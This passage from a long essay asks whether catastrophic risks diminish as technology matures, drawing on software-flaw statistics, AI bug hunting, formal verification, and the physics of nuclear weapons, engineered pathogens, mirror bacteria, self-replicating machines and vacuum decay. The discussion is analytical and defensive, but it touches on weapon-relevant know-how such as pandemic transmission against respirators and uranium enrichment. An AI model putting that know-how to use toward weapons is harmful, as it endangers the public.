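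Suppose a flaw causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it has caused none after t hours, and is therefore still there, is e^(−λt). The expected failure rate from that flaw after t hours is then

λ × e^(−λt)

This is small if λ is large, because programmers have almost certainly fixed the flaw by then. It is also small if λ is tiny, because the flaw hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/t, where the expression equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. No flaw can contribute more than that, so for a program that started with N flaws

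failure rate after time t ≤ N/(et)

After 1,000 hours of use, a program that started with 100 flaws will fail at most once every 27 hours, on average. After 100,000 hours, it will fail at most once every 2,700 hours, or about 16 weeks. To calculate these limits, engineers need to estimate how many flaws the program started with, but not how often each one causes a failure.

The limit falls only as 1/t, and a hazard rate that falls as 1/t adds up to an infinite total over unlimited time. The number of failures is still finite, because there are only N flaws and programmers fix each one after it causes a failure. A program with 100 flaws can therefore fail at most 100 times, however long people use it. If the failure rate stayed at the limit, all 100 failures would happen between the first hour and the fifteenth. It can't stay there for long, because the limit assumes the worst possible flaws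 at every moment, and the worst flaws after 10 hours are not the worst after 100. A flaw that causes a failure every 10 hours will almost certainly be gone by 100 hours.

Bishop and Bloomfield also mention the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small flaws. Such flaws never run out, and fixing them doesn't change the failure rate, no matter how long the work goes on.

They compared their limit with records of real failures. In an experiment with three programs with 31 flaws in total, most of the times between failures were longer than the limit required, and the one that fell far short was caused by a faulty repair. Some telephone switches did more than ten times better than the limit. But their reliability dropped after years of service, apparently because phone companies had installed switches at new sites, which used the software differently from the earlier sites.

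### Why large programs improve so slowly

Measurements of IBM's mainframe operating systems showed that the chance of the next test failing was about k/t, where t is the number of tests so far and k is a constant. This chance falls much more slowly than the chance that a single flaw remains hidden, which falls exponentially.

*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains the difference. A large program has many flaws, and some cause failures thousands of times as often as others. Testers find the frequent ones first. Most of the remaining failures then come from rarer flaws, which take longer to find, and after those come rarer ones still. The failure rate from each kind of flaw falls exponentially with testing time t, but the total falls roughly as k/t, where k is a constant, over a very wide range of t.

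Engineers have a rule of thumb that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect it to run 10,000 hours without failing. Brady and colleagues argue that this is the best case and that software usually does worse.

The formula also implies that the number of flaws left falls by about the same amount each time total testing grows tenfold. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and k is 50. Each tenfold increase uncovers about 115 of them, so finding them all takes almost nine such increases. If the pattern starts after one day of testing, the last flaw turns up after more than a million years, so even a finite number of flaws can take too long to run out in practice.

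Brady and colleagues also found that testing removes only the flaws that the tests touch. They describe a familiar experience in which a team tests a program until failures become rare, then passes it to another tester, who quickly finds several important bugs. The first team had removed the flaws that its own tests could reach, but many others remained.

Even one remaining flaw may be too many in a system that must never fail. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) examines this case. Suppose a program starts with one flaw, and testers run it for 1,000 hours and fix the flaw if it appears. In the worst case, the chance that they miss the flaw and it later causes a failure is 25 percent within 1,000 hours after testing, 70 percent within 9,000, and 99 percent within a million. But if the program had only a 1 percent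 chance of starting with a flaw, the chance of failure stays below 1 percent over any period. Lasting safety therefore requires confidence that no flaws remain, which is much harder to get than confidence that few do.

### Counting security flaws

The discussion so far treats failures as accidents. A flaw that an ordinary user would run into only once in a trillion hours hardly matters for reliability, but an attacker can go looking for it. We therefore need separate evidence on whether security flaws run out.

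The first large study found little sign that security flaws run out. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, Rescorla used a public database of known flaws to study one release each of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, with between 39 and 111 recorded flaws apiece. If the flaws in a release were running out, people should have found fewer of them each quarter. None of the four showed a clear decline. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

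When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 flaws that he could date, the supply seemed to shrink, with a half-life of roughly three years (he gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another). But this method exaggerates the decline, because a program released in 2000 could not have had a ten-year-old flaw by 2003. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. That conclusion is fairly weak, because the records were full of errors and each program had few flaws, so a slow decline could easily have gone undetected.

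He still inferred from it that publishing flaws might not be worthwhile. When somebody publishes a flaw, attackers can use it against everyone who has not yet installed the fix. Publishing is worth that risk if it leaves attackers with noticeably fewer flaws to find. If the supply is practically endless, each publication helps attackers without shrinking the supply.

Ozment and Schechter had better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, and traced each flaw back through old versions of the code to find when it had entered. People reported 140 flaws in the seven and a half years after May 1998, and 87 of them were already in the code at the start of that period. The researchers concentrated on this original group because later changes to the code could not add to it. People reported 58 of these flaws in the first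 half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall.

The number of original flaws left to find was therefore shrinking, but slowly. Half of those found during the study took more than 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter tried seven mathematical models on the data, and only one fitted acceptably. They used it to estimate that 67.6 percent of the original flaws had been found, which would leave about 40. This estimate is somewhat doubtful, because the model's rate of discovery eventually falls as 1/t, so the expected number of discoveries grows without limit.

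A fall in discoveries could mean that there were fewer flaws or that fewer people were searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The extra contributors may have found more flaws, or they may have joined because there were more flaws to fix.

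Later work supports the slow decline. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD up to 2020, covering 263 flaws, and added the web browser Firefox from 2011, with 1,630 flaws. In both, the number of known flaws per line of code generally fell from release to release. Half of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than 477 days and a tenth more than 7.3 years. For Firefox, the figures were 308 days and 4.2 years. These lifetimes include only flaws somebody eventually found, so the real ones must be longer. The newest releases may also look safer than they are, because people have had less time to search them.

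Not every program follows this pattern. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no significant rise or fall in security bugs across a collection of projects, although some projects trended strongly up or down.

### Old code and new code

Shi and colleagues found that code added to OpenBSD and Firefox in later years wasn't reliably safer than the code written earlier. The programs improved because people kept repairing the old code, but each release also introduced new flaws.

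Google's Android phone operating system shows what happens when developers introduce new flaws more slowly. Many of Android's worst flaws were errors in how programs use memory, which some programming languages allow and others largely prevent. Google could not easily rewrite millions of lines of old code, so it left most of it alone and increasingly wrote new code in the safer languages.

Memory flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, a security company's blog. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* gives a projection of 36 for 2024. Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) reports that their share of all Android flaws dropped from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and then to under 20 percent in 2025. The drop in number matters because the share would also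 fall if other kinds of flaw became more common.

Surprisingly, the amount of code in the unsafe languages was still growing. Google (2024) explains this by saying that flaws decay exponentially. It cites a 2022 study that found the vast majority of flaws in new or recently changed code. Unchanged old code becomes safer as people find its flaws.

This is the best evidence in software for the hopeful view of maturity, because it suggests that most danger comes from change and fades when change stops. But how quickly it fades matters a great deal. If flaws have a half-life of three years, 99.9 percent of them are gone after the code has been left alone for 30 years. If the rate of discovery instead falls as 1/t, as Brady and colleagues would expect, the rate after 30 years is still a tenth of the rate after three.

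If software has both easy and hard flaws, the easy ones disappear first, so the decline can look exponential for several years and slow down only later, when the hard ones become noticeable. However, Ozment and Schechter found that an exponential curve did not fit their seven and a half years of OpenBSD data. A civilization that stopped inventing would have to worry about the hard flaws for much longer than any software company has existed.

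Android also shows a faster way to eliminate flaws. The safer languages prevent almost a whole class of them at once, so nobody has to find them one by one.

### AI-assisted bug hunts

Until recently, finding serious flaws took skilled people a lot of time, and there were too few of them to search all software. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to do much of this work. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, finished a two-year competition in August 2025 in which AI systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws the organizers had planted. The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, along with 18 real ones the organizers had not known about.

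Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched Firefox for two weeks with its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found 22 security flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe. In April, Mozilla announced that a single new version of the browser fixed 271 flaws found by a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. For comparison, Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 flaws over nine years, or about 180 a year, although the two counts may not define a flaw in the same way.

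Mozilla argued that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. If that is true, the large number of discoveries is a sign that the flaws are finally running out.

Brady and colleagues' theory also predicts such a flood whenever a new kind of tester arrives, however many flaws remain. A better test would be to search the same unchanged code again with a stronger system and see whether it finds fewer flaws. In Firefox, the later search found far more flaws than the earlier one, though it may simply have been a bigger search. Either way, many more flaws were within reach than earlier discoveries had suggested. Claude Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that was present for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied and had escaped every audit since.

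Maintainers of smaller projects have had a more mixed experience. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer tool built into billions of devices. During 2025 he complained repeatedly about worthless reports written with AI, and in January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. But in September 2025 he praised a researcher who used AI tools to compile a long list of genuine bugs, about 50 of which the project soon fixed. Most were not security flaws. The number of reports is a bad measure of how many flaws are left.

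Even a perfect search would find flaws only in the code it covered. Firefox gets a new version about every month, and AI systems also help people write new code faster. Software therefore can't yet provide evidence of what would happen at technological maturity, when searching would be very powerful and no new code would be written.

### Proving that no flaws remain

Searching a program for flaws can hardly ever show that it has none. Formal verification is meant to show this by proving mathematically that the program always does what its specification requires. The proof covers every possible input, including those no tester would think to try.

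The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all the others can do. In 2009 a team at the Australian research center NICTA completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code behave as specified. Testing had found 16 flaws before the team began the proof, and work on the proof revealed another 144. Testing had therefore found only a tenth of the flaws eventually found, even in a small program written by experts.

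The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing the tools the team needed. The first version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied had about 10 million lines of code. At the same effort per line, verifying it would take more than 20,000 person-years, and large programs are usually harder to verify than small ones. Better tools, including AI systems that write proofs, could greatly reduce this work.

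A proof also depends on its assumptions. The original proof for seL4 assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Later proofs showed that the kernel could prevent programs from passing information to each other, but did not cover leaks through the timing of operations.

In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a class of flaws that affected nearly all modern processors. Since the 1990s, processors had saved time by guessing what a program would do next and starting on the work early. The researchers showed that this guessing could expose information a program was supposed to keep secret. The proofs for seL4, an operating system kernel, did not model the guessing, so they remained valid but did not rule out the leak.

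Spectre makes it harder to say what N means in Bishop and Bloomfield's formula. In 2017, someone could reasonably have counted zero flaws in a verified program. The program did not change in 2018, but people learned about a kind of failure that nobody had included in the count. A mature civilization might likewise prove that its defenses stop every attack of a known kind. The proof would be useful, but it would not cover kinds of attack that nobody had thought of.

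### When the first failure is fatal

Software becomes safer largely because people repair it after it fails. In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, every improvement comes from a failure, but a civilization can't learn this way from a failure that destroys it.

Suppose there are five hidden dangers, each of which strikes once in 1,000 years on average. If people survive each strike and then remove its cause, fewer than two dangers will be left after 1,000 years, on average, and the risk will have fallen by almost two thirds. If the first strike ends civilization, people never get the chance to remove a danger, so the risk stays at 0.5 percent a year until that strike, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is less than 1 percent. Having a finite number of dangers makes people safer over time only in the first case.

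Software developers can also test a copy of their program and restart it whenever it crashes. There is only one world, so people have to find the worst dangers by calculation or by experiments small enough to be safe. This sometimes works. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. But even a careful calculation can omit something important, as the seL4 proof did by leaving out the behavior of the processor.

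## What advantages would physics and biology leave an attacker?

Nobody can rewrite the laws of physics the way programmers can rewrite a program that is too easy to attack. If those laws give attackers an advantage in some domain, the advantage will remain at technological maturity. Its size depends heavily on the weapon.

### Nuclear explosives

Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 80 trillion joules, roughly 20 million times as much as a kilogram of TNT. Fission releases more energy because the forces inside the nucleus are much stronger than the chemical bonds between atoms, which are all that TNT rearranges.

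Chemical bonds also hold together walls, armor and people. Diamond has some of the strongest, and separating a kilogram of it into single atoms takes about 60 million joules. Fissioning one kilogram of uranium releases enough energy to do that to more than 1,300 tonnes of diamond. Better materials won't close a gap of that size, so no city will ever withstand a nuclear explosion in its center.

Distance protects people from bombs much better than armor does. The energy of a blast spreads through a volume, so the radius of destruction grows only as the cube root of the bomb's energy. A one-kiloton bomb flattens most houses within about 0.7 kilometers, and a one-megaton bomb, with a thousand times the energy, does so within about 7 kilometers. The larger blast covers about 150 square kilometers, or about a millionth of the Earth's land. If people were spread evenly over all that land, 10,000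 such blasts would reach only about 1 percent of them. Fallout and soot from fires travel much further, so people would also need shelters and stored food.

Defenders can also stop a bomb before it explodes. The ease of breaking things helps them here, because an interceptor only has to damage the warhead. But they have to find the bomb first, which is hard if it is hidden in a truck.

The remaining defense is control of materials. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so getting one kilogram of uranium-235 takes at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium, or about 50,000 tonnes of ordinary rock. In theory, separating that kilogram takes less energy than boiling a kettle, and real plants use far more, so enrichment could become much easier, as Bostrom fears. If inspectors could no longer detect a weapons program by its large factories, they would have to track the uranium itself.

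No technology will remove the attacker's advantage close to a nuclear bomb. A civilization that spread out across its planet and monitored its uranium could probably still survive as a whole, but its survival would be less certain if it kept half its people in cities.

### Pathogens

Masks and air filters can stop an airborne virus that nobody has identified yet. How good they have to be depends on how easily the virus spreads.

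An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 15 others. Suppose an engineered virus raises that to 20, and everybody wears a respirator that blocks 90 percent of the virus in each direction. Only 1 percent gets through both people's respirators, so each case would cause about 0.2 new cases. But people take respirators off to eat and sleep. If a tenth of infections normally happen at those times, each case would still cause about 2.2 new cases, and the outbreak would grow. Air filters or ultraviolet lamps that removed 80 percent of the virus from indoor air would bring the number down to about 0.4.

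An attacker couldn't beat a good filter by making the virus smaller. Very small particles move randomly and hit the filter's fibers, so filters catch them at least as well as somewhat larger ones. Reusable respirators for eight billion people, at $30 each, would cost $240 billion, or about 0.2 percent of a year's world output. Pathogens that spread through food, water, insects or touch would require other defenses.

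Defenders need to have their equipment ready before the attack. If infections double every three days, a single case becomes a million in 60 days, and 39 days later the total exceeds the world's population. Defenders who notice the first thousand cases have about 70 days left, which is enough time to hand out billions of respirators but not to manufacture them.

A slow disease might go unnoticed for much longer. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981. But laboratories can now read the genetic material in sewage and look for any sequence that is becoming more common, even if nobody yet knows that it causes illness. A slow disease would also leave more time to respond.

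Defenders who prepare therefore seem to be in a good position to protect people from biological attacks. But nobody has tested such a defense against an engineered pathogen. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many countries ran short of masks, and many people refused to wear them.

### Mirror life

Defending all other living things is harder. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

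In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create them unless new evidence showed that they were safe. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape both and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what to restrict. One difficulty was deciding how early in the research to stop, because individual mirror molecules can't reproduce and might make useful drugs.

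A respirator would stop a mirror bacterium as well as an ordinary one. But respirators wouldn't protect crops or forests, and bacteria living in soil would persist even if people stopped infecting one another. Survivors might have to grow their food in sealed buildings, at least until somebody developed mirror viruses or other agents that could attack the bacteria outdoors.

All this is inference from ordinary bacteria. Mirror bacteria might grow poorly because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, but the scientists didn't think anyone should rely on that. If they are right about the rest, a mirror bacterium would be closer to a black ball than anything else in biology, and they recognized the danger while it was still years away.

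### Self-replicating machines

Engineers might someday build microscopic machines that turn living matter into copies of themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) put the shortest plausible copying time for such machines at about 100 seconds. At that rate, a single machine and its copies would use up the roughly 10^15 kilograms of living matter on Earth in about 109 doublings, or about three hours.

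The machines would also give off a lot of heat, and the faster they worked, the hotter the Earth would get. Freitas assumed that they would use about 100 million joules to process each kilogram, or 10^23 joules for all living matter.

| Time to consume all living matter | Average heat per square meter of the Earth |
|---|---|
| 20 months | 4 watts |
| 1 month | 75 watts |
| 1 day | 2,300 watts |
| 3 hours | 18,000 watts |

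For comparison, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter. Freitas estimated that the 20-month case would add about 4°C to global warming, close to the level climate scientists would notice immediately. Faster machines would be detected sooner. But the 20-month figure depends on how much energy he assumed the machines would need. If they needed only 10 million joules per kilogram, they could finish in two months with the same warming.

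A mailing-list reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, raised the better objection that an attacker could scatter the machines around the world before they began to multiply. If they doubled every 100 seconds, they would produce 4 watts per square meter after eating only about three millionths of all living matter. At that pace they would eat the rest in half an hour. Defenders would see the attack but could do little about it unless their own machines were already everywhere.

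Heat would slow the attack before it finished. A surface at the boiling point of water radiates only about 1,100 watts per square meter, so if the machines couldn't work at higher temperatures, they would need two or three days to finish. McCluskey doubted even this kind of limit, because the machines might release some of the heat without being slowed.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle say that effective countermeasures should be possible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The computer scientist Bill Joy worried that a worldwide shield of defensive machines might malfunction and attack the living world.

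The heat limit favors defenders against machines that spread slowly or from one place. Only a permanent patrol would be quick enough to stop machines that attackers have scattered in advance. These calculations are less certain than those about nuclear weapons, because nobody has built the machines or the patrol.

### Unbreakable codes

Cryptography is unusual because it has a provably perfect defense. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a "yes" or a "no" that nobody else can read. They toss a coin beforehand and keep the result secret. If it landed heads, she sends the true answer, and if tails, the opposite. An eavesdropper who hears "yes" learns nothing about the true answer, because either answer was equally likely to produce it.

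A longer message needs one secret coin toss for each binary digit, a method called the one-time pad. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that it gives perfect secrecy:

P(message | what the eavesdropper hears) = P(message)

Even at technological maturity, a more powerful computer won't help the eavesdropper, because what they hear contains no information about the message except its length.

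The proof assumes that the two sides share a secret random key as long as all their messages combined, and that they never reuse any part of it. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some of its pads twice, which let American codebreakers read all or part of about 3,000 messages. The proof also covers only secrecy. An attacker can still cut the cable, bribe Bob or steal the message after Bob has read it. The attacker can even reverse Alice's answer without knowing what it was, though other provably secure codes make such tampering easy to detect.

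Most encryption relies on a short, reusable key, and nobody has proved that this is secure. But each bit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys, with almost no extra work for the user. If testing a key took only the energy that Landauer's limit requires for erasing one bit, trying every 256-bit key would take about three trillion times as much energy as the Sun will give off in ten billion years. An attacker would need a shortcut, such as the one the mathematician Peter Shor found in 1994, which would let a large quantum computer break several widely used codes.

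Defenders can therefore keep a secret forever if they manage their keys perfectly. This is an exception to the idea that attackers always win eventually, but it doesn't stop a bomb or a virus.

### Settled star systems

The distances between stars give some support to MacAskill's suggestion, in his essay for Forethought, that settlers might be able to hold their star systems indefinitely. An attacker aiming a laser at a target four light-years away sees where it was four years ago, and the beam takes another four years to arrive. If a space habitat accelerated in a random direction at one millionth of Earth's gravity over those eight years, it would end up about 300 million kilometers from where its observed course would have taken it.

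An attacker could send a projectile that steers toward a planet, which can't move out of the way. A one-kilogram projectile at 90 percent of the speed of light carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb. But at that speed, hitting even a small piece of debris could destroy the projectile. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, a 2026 forum post by Jordan Stone, suggests surrounding star systems with debris fields for a similar reason.

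Other writers expect expansion to increase the dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely, partly because somebody could aim an asteroid at the Earth, a danger that also worries Ord. In a 2018 paper in *Futures*, the philosopher Phil Torres argued that settlements would develop into different cultures and even species, too far apart for any government to keep the peace. Each would then have reason to fear the others and perhaps to strike first.

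Stone's main concern is the number of actors. His earlier post, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists dangers that might destroy a galactic civilization, including self-replicating spacecraft, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself) and vacuum decay. As in Sotos's model, each new actor who could cause such a catastrophe would add to the risk. If 100 billion systems were settled, each system's risk would have to stay below 1 in 10 trillion per century to keep the total risk at 1 percent. Stone quotes Ord as saying that such a civilization would undergo "100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century", at least for risks that nobody can defend against.

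Stone's position is closer to MacAskill's than this sounds. He thinks fundamental physics probably favors defenders in space, and that self-replicating spacecraft might be easy to stop unless they can first multiply in uninhabited space. His estimate of the chance that some danger could destroy a galactic civilization varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 percent.

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that many dangers wouldn't reach everyone. A hostile AI or a computer virus needs somebody to receive it, and some settlers would leave to avoid contact with Earth. The reply acknowledges that vacuum collapse might be an exception.

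MacAskill is discussing conquest, where distance probably does favor the defender, especially if people live in habitats that can move. Deudney's and Torres's arguments are strongest while settlements are close together, as they would be within the solar system. Over longer distances, the dispute depends mostly on whether there is any weapon that distance doesn't weaken.

### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the best candidate for such a weapon. Physicists describe even empty space as containing fields, which have settled into a low-energy state. That state may be only a local low point, like a hollow partway down a hill. If so, a small region could drop to a lower energy and form a spreading bubble.

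*Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics, compares this to bubbles in a fizzy drink. Making the surface of a bubble takes energy, and converting its inside releases energy:

energy of the bubble = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

A bubble whose radius R is less than 2σ/ε shrinks, and a larger one grows, where σ is the energy per unit of surface area and ε is the energy released per unit of volume. The wall of a growing bubble would soon move at almost the speed of light, so it would arrive with practically no warning. The bubble would destroy everything it reached, and the familiar laws of physics would no longer hold inside it.

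*How stable is our vacuum?* (Hut and Rees, 1983) used cosmic rays, the fast particles that fly through space, to assess whether a particle accelerator could start such a bubble. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that two of these particles must often have collided, with energies of up to 10^20 electronvolts, in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. That is about 7 million times the energy of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful accelerator. If such collisions could destroy the vacuum, they would already have done so.

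This argument suffers from survivorship bias, because nobody could observe a universe in which the vacuum had decayed around them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to correct for this using the age of the Earth. If catastrophes destroy a region of space once every τ years on average, the chance that the region lasts t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ were small, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

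They then used an estimate that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. That gave an upper bound of one in a trillion on the yearly risk from accelerators.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that we can't infer anything about most catastrophes from the Earth's age. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't yet exist, so a planet that formed late has had no more catastrophes to avoid than one that formed early. The objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's age only for vacuum decay. For disasters that would turn planets into black holes or strange matter, they cite the survival of the solar system's other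 planets and of very old stars.

Kent also thought the figure of 1,000 was too generous. On sufficiently cautious assumptions it would be only 10, which would raise the bound to 10^−10 a year. With eight billion people, a risk of that size would mean an expected 0.8 deaths a year, not counting future generations. Kent doubted that anyone should call even 10^−12 "reassuringly small".

A bound on risk is also only as reliable as the argument for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg note in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, had run for five years with a flawed safety report before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that an argument was wrong, and a 1 in a million yearly risk if it was, the yearly risk would be at least 1 in 10 billion, whatever bound the argument gave.

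Still, the case for the safety of existing accelerators is very strong. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found no basis for concern. The risk from strange matter depends on less well-understood physics, but *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* concluded that the danger was negligible beyond reasonable doubt.

### Experiments that nature has not tried

None of these arguments covers an experiment that has no natural counterpart. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound doesn't generally apply to disasters that only technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microorganisms. The bound also doesn't apply to some deliberate attempts to destroy the vacuum.

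Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated what such an attempt would take if the vacuum is unstable in the way current measurements suggest. Someone would have to bring together about 1,000 Higgs bosons, a type of heavy particle, in one tiny region. This would require only about 500 joules, enough to lift a person one meter. But when just two particles collide, the chance of producing the right arrangement is roughly e^(−1000), or 1 in 10^434, however energetic they are. Cosmic rays are therefore harmless, but that isn't evidence that a machine designed to bring all the particles together would be safe, because no natural collision is known to have involved so many.

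Strumia speculates that a future accelerator might trigger vacuum decay by sending in a wave of Higgs bosons from all sides at once. *Destroying the universe* argues that preparing such a wave looks almost impossible, even for a very advanced civilization. Producing even one of the bosons would require an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Some physicists think tiny black holes could also trigger the decay, but making them with existing methods would require an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the galaxy. The essay gives about a 25 percent chance that an advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay by any method.

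Stone, Saleh and colleagues contacted 105 physicists for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) and got 20 replies. On average, the respondents put the chance that the vacuum can decay at 45.6 percent. When asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay if it is possible, eleven said there was no chance, and five put the chance at 90 percent or more. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 percent, but the answers they describe imply an average of at least 25 percent. Neither average means much, because most of the answers lie at the extremes.

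Several of the physicists who answered zero argued that the hot early universe, or some event in the billions of years since, would already have triggered the decay. The early universe is weaker evidence than it seems, because Strumia finds that heat also raises the barrier to decay. Those at the other extreme argued that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. That claim is too strong, because general relativity allows a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could make one when the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter.

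If vacuum decay can be triggered, it would be a permanent vulnerability, since no shield could stop the resulting bubble. Distance would help only a little. *Destroying the universe* models a civilization expanding at the speed of light and finds that settlements at its frontier survive, because a bubble that starts behind them can never catch up.

### Minds with backups

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a civilization of digital minds. Ordinary pandemics would not threaten it, because a biological virus can't infect a computer chip. It could also use nuclear power or stored energy to survive an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption that blocked out the Sun for several years.

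Copies would also protect digital minds from local attacks. Suppose a mind has copies in five places, each with an independent 1 percent chance of destruction per century, and somebody replaces any lost copy. The chance of losing all five in the same century is about 1 in 10 billion. If a bomb destroyed a city, its digital residents would lose only the memories they had formed since their last backup.

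The closest equivalent of a pandemic would be a computer virus. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that one is very unlikely to evolve by accident, because error correction can prevent almost all the copying mistakes that evolution depends on. An attacker could still write one, and might be able to erase all five copies if they shared a flaw. Keeping copies offline or on different systems would reduce this risk. *AGI and Lock-in* relies mainly on policing to stop anyone from making such viruses, rather than on defenses against them.

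Backups would also not protect people who remained biological. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an AI civilization would not need humans for anything, so it could survive a pandemic that killed all of them.

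## Could anyone know that the last danger had been found?

A civilization can't defend against a danger it hasn't found, so one that hoped to be safe at technological maturity would want to know whether it had found every danger. Tabarrok writes that statistics can't settle the vulnerable world hypothesis until somebody draws a black ball or the urn is empty.

A safe record can't make anyone certain that no dangers remain until every discovery has been made, but it can be good evidence before then. Suppose discoveries are balls drawn from an urn of 1,000, and exactly one ball is black, meaning catastrophic. The chance that it is still in the urn after 950 draws is only 5 percent, so 950 safe draws would be a reason to doubt that there was a black ball. But this calculation depends on the total number of balls, and nobody knows how many discoveries are left, even if discovery seems to have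 ended.

### What a safe record can rule out

People who don't know the size of the urn can still put a limit on the risk of the next draw. If every draw independently has the same chance p of being black, the chance of n safe draws in a row is (1 − p)^n. That is less than 5 percent if p is more than about 3/n, which gives statisticians their "rule of three":

after n safe draws, p is at most about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence)

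After 1,000 safe draws, the limit is 0.3 percent. If p were that high, civilization would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 draws. The same is true for any n, so a safe record can never rule out a very high risk over a future as long as the past. To be 95 percent confident that the total risk from all future draws was below 5 percent, people would need about 58 past safe draws for every future draw.

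The limit also depends on what counts as a draw. Supporting Tabarrok's figure of at most one black ball for every 500 million white ones would require about 1.5 billion safe draws. The United States has granted more than 12 million patents, and counting each as a draw gives a limit of about 1 in 4 million. But most patents are for inventions that nobody thought could end civilization, such as better hinges. If only 100 discoveries in history gave people a new source of energy or a new way of altering living things, and only discoveries like these could be black, the upper limit on the chance that the next one is black is 3 percent.

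The rule applies to years as well as draws. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years without a nuclear war between them rule out only a yearly risk above about 4 percent.

The biggest problem is the assumption that p stays the same. Suppose the chance of drawing a black ball grows by 1 percent with each draw as technology becomes more powerful. After 1,000 safe draws, the upper limit on the chance that the next ball is black is about 3 percent, ten times as high as when p is constant. Most of the early draws carried almost no risk, so surviving them shows very little, and in effect only the last hundred count. Similarly, thousands of years of using stone tools safely are no evidence about whether biotechnology is safe.

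### Estimating the chance of a surprise

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked on a different problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War. They wanted to estimate how often they would meet something they had never seen before. The Good-Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, is

chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of finds

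If a naturalist catches 500 butterflies and 15 species turn up exactly once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 3 percent. Seeing many species only once suggests that there are others the naturalist hasn't seen at all.

Suppose that 200 scientists each name the most dangerous technology they can think of, and 12 of the technologies get only one vote. The chance that another scientist would name something new is about 12 in 200, or 6 percent. That figure can't be used to work out how many dangers are missing from the list. There could be one that 6 percent of scientists would name, or 600 that would each be named by one scientist in 10,000.

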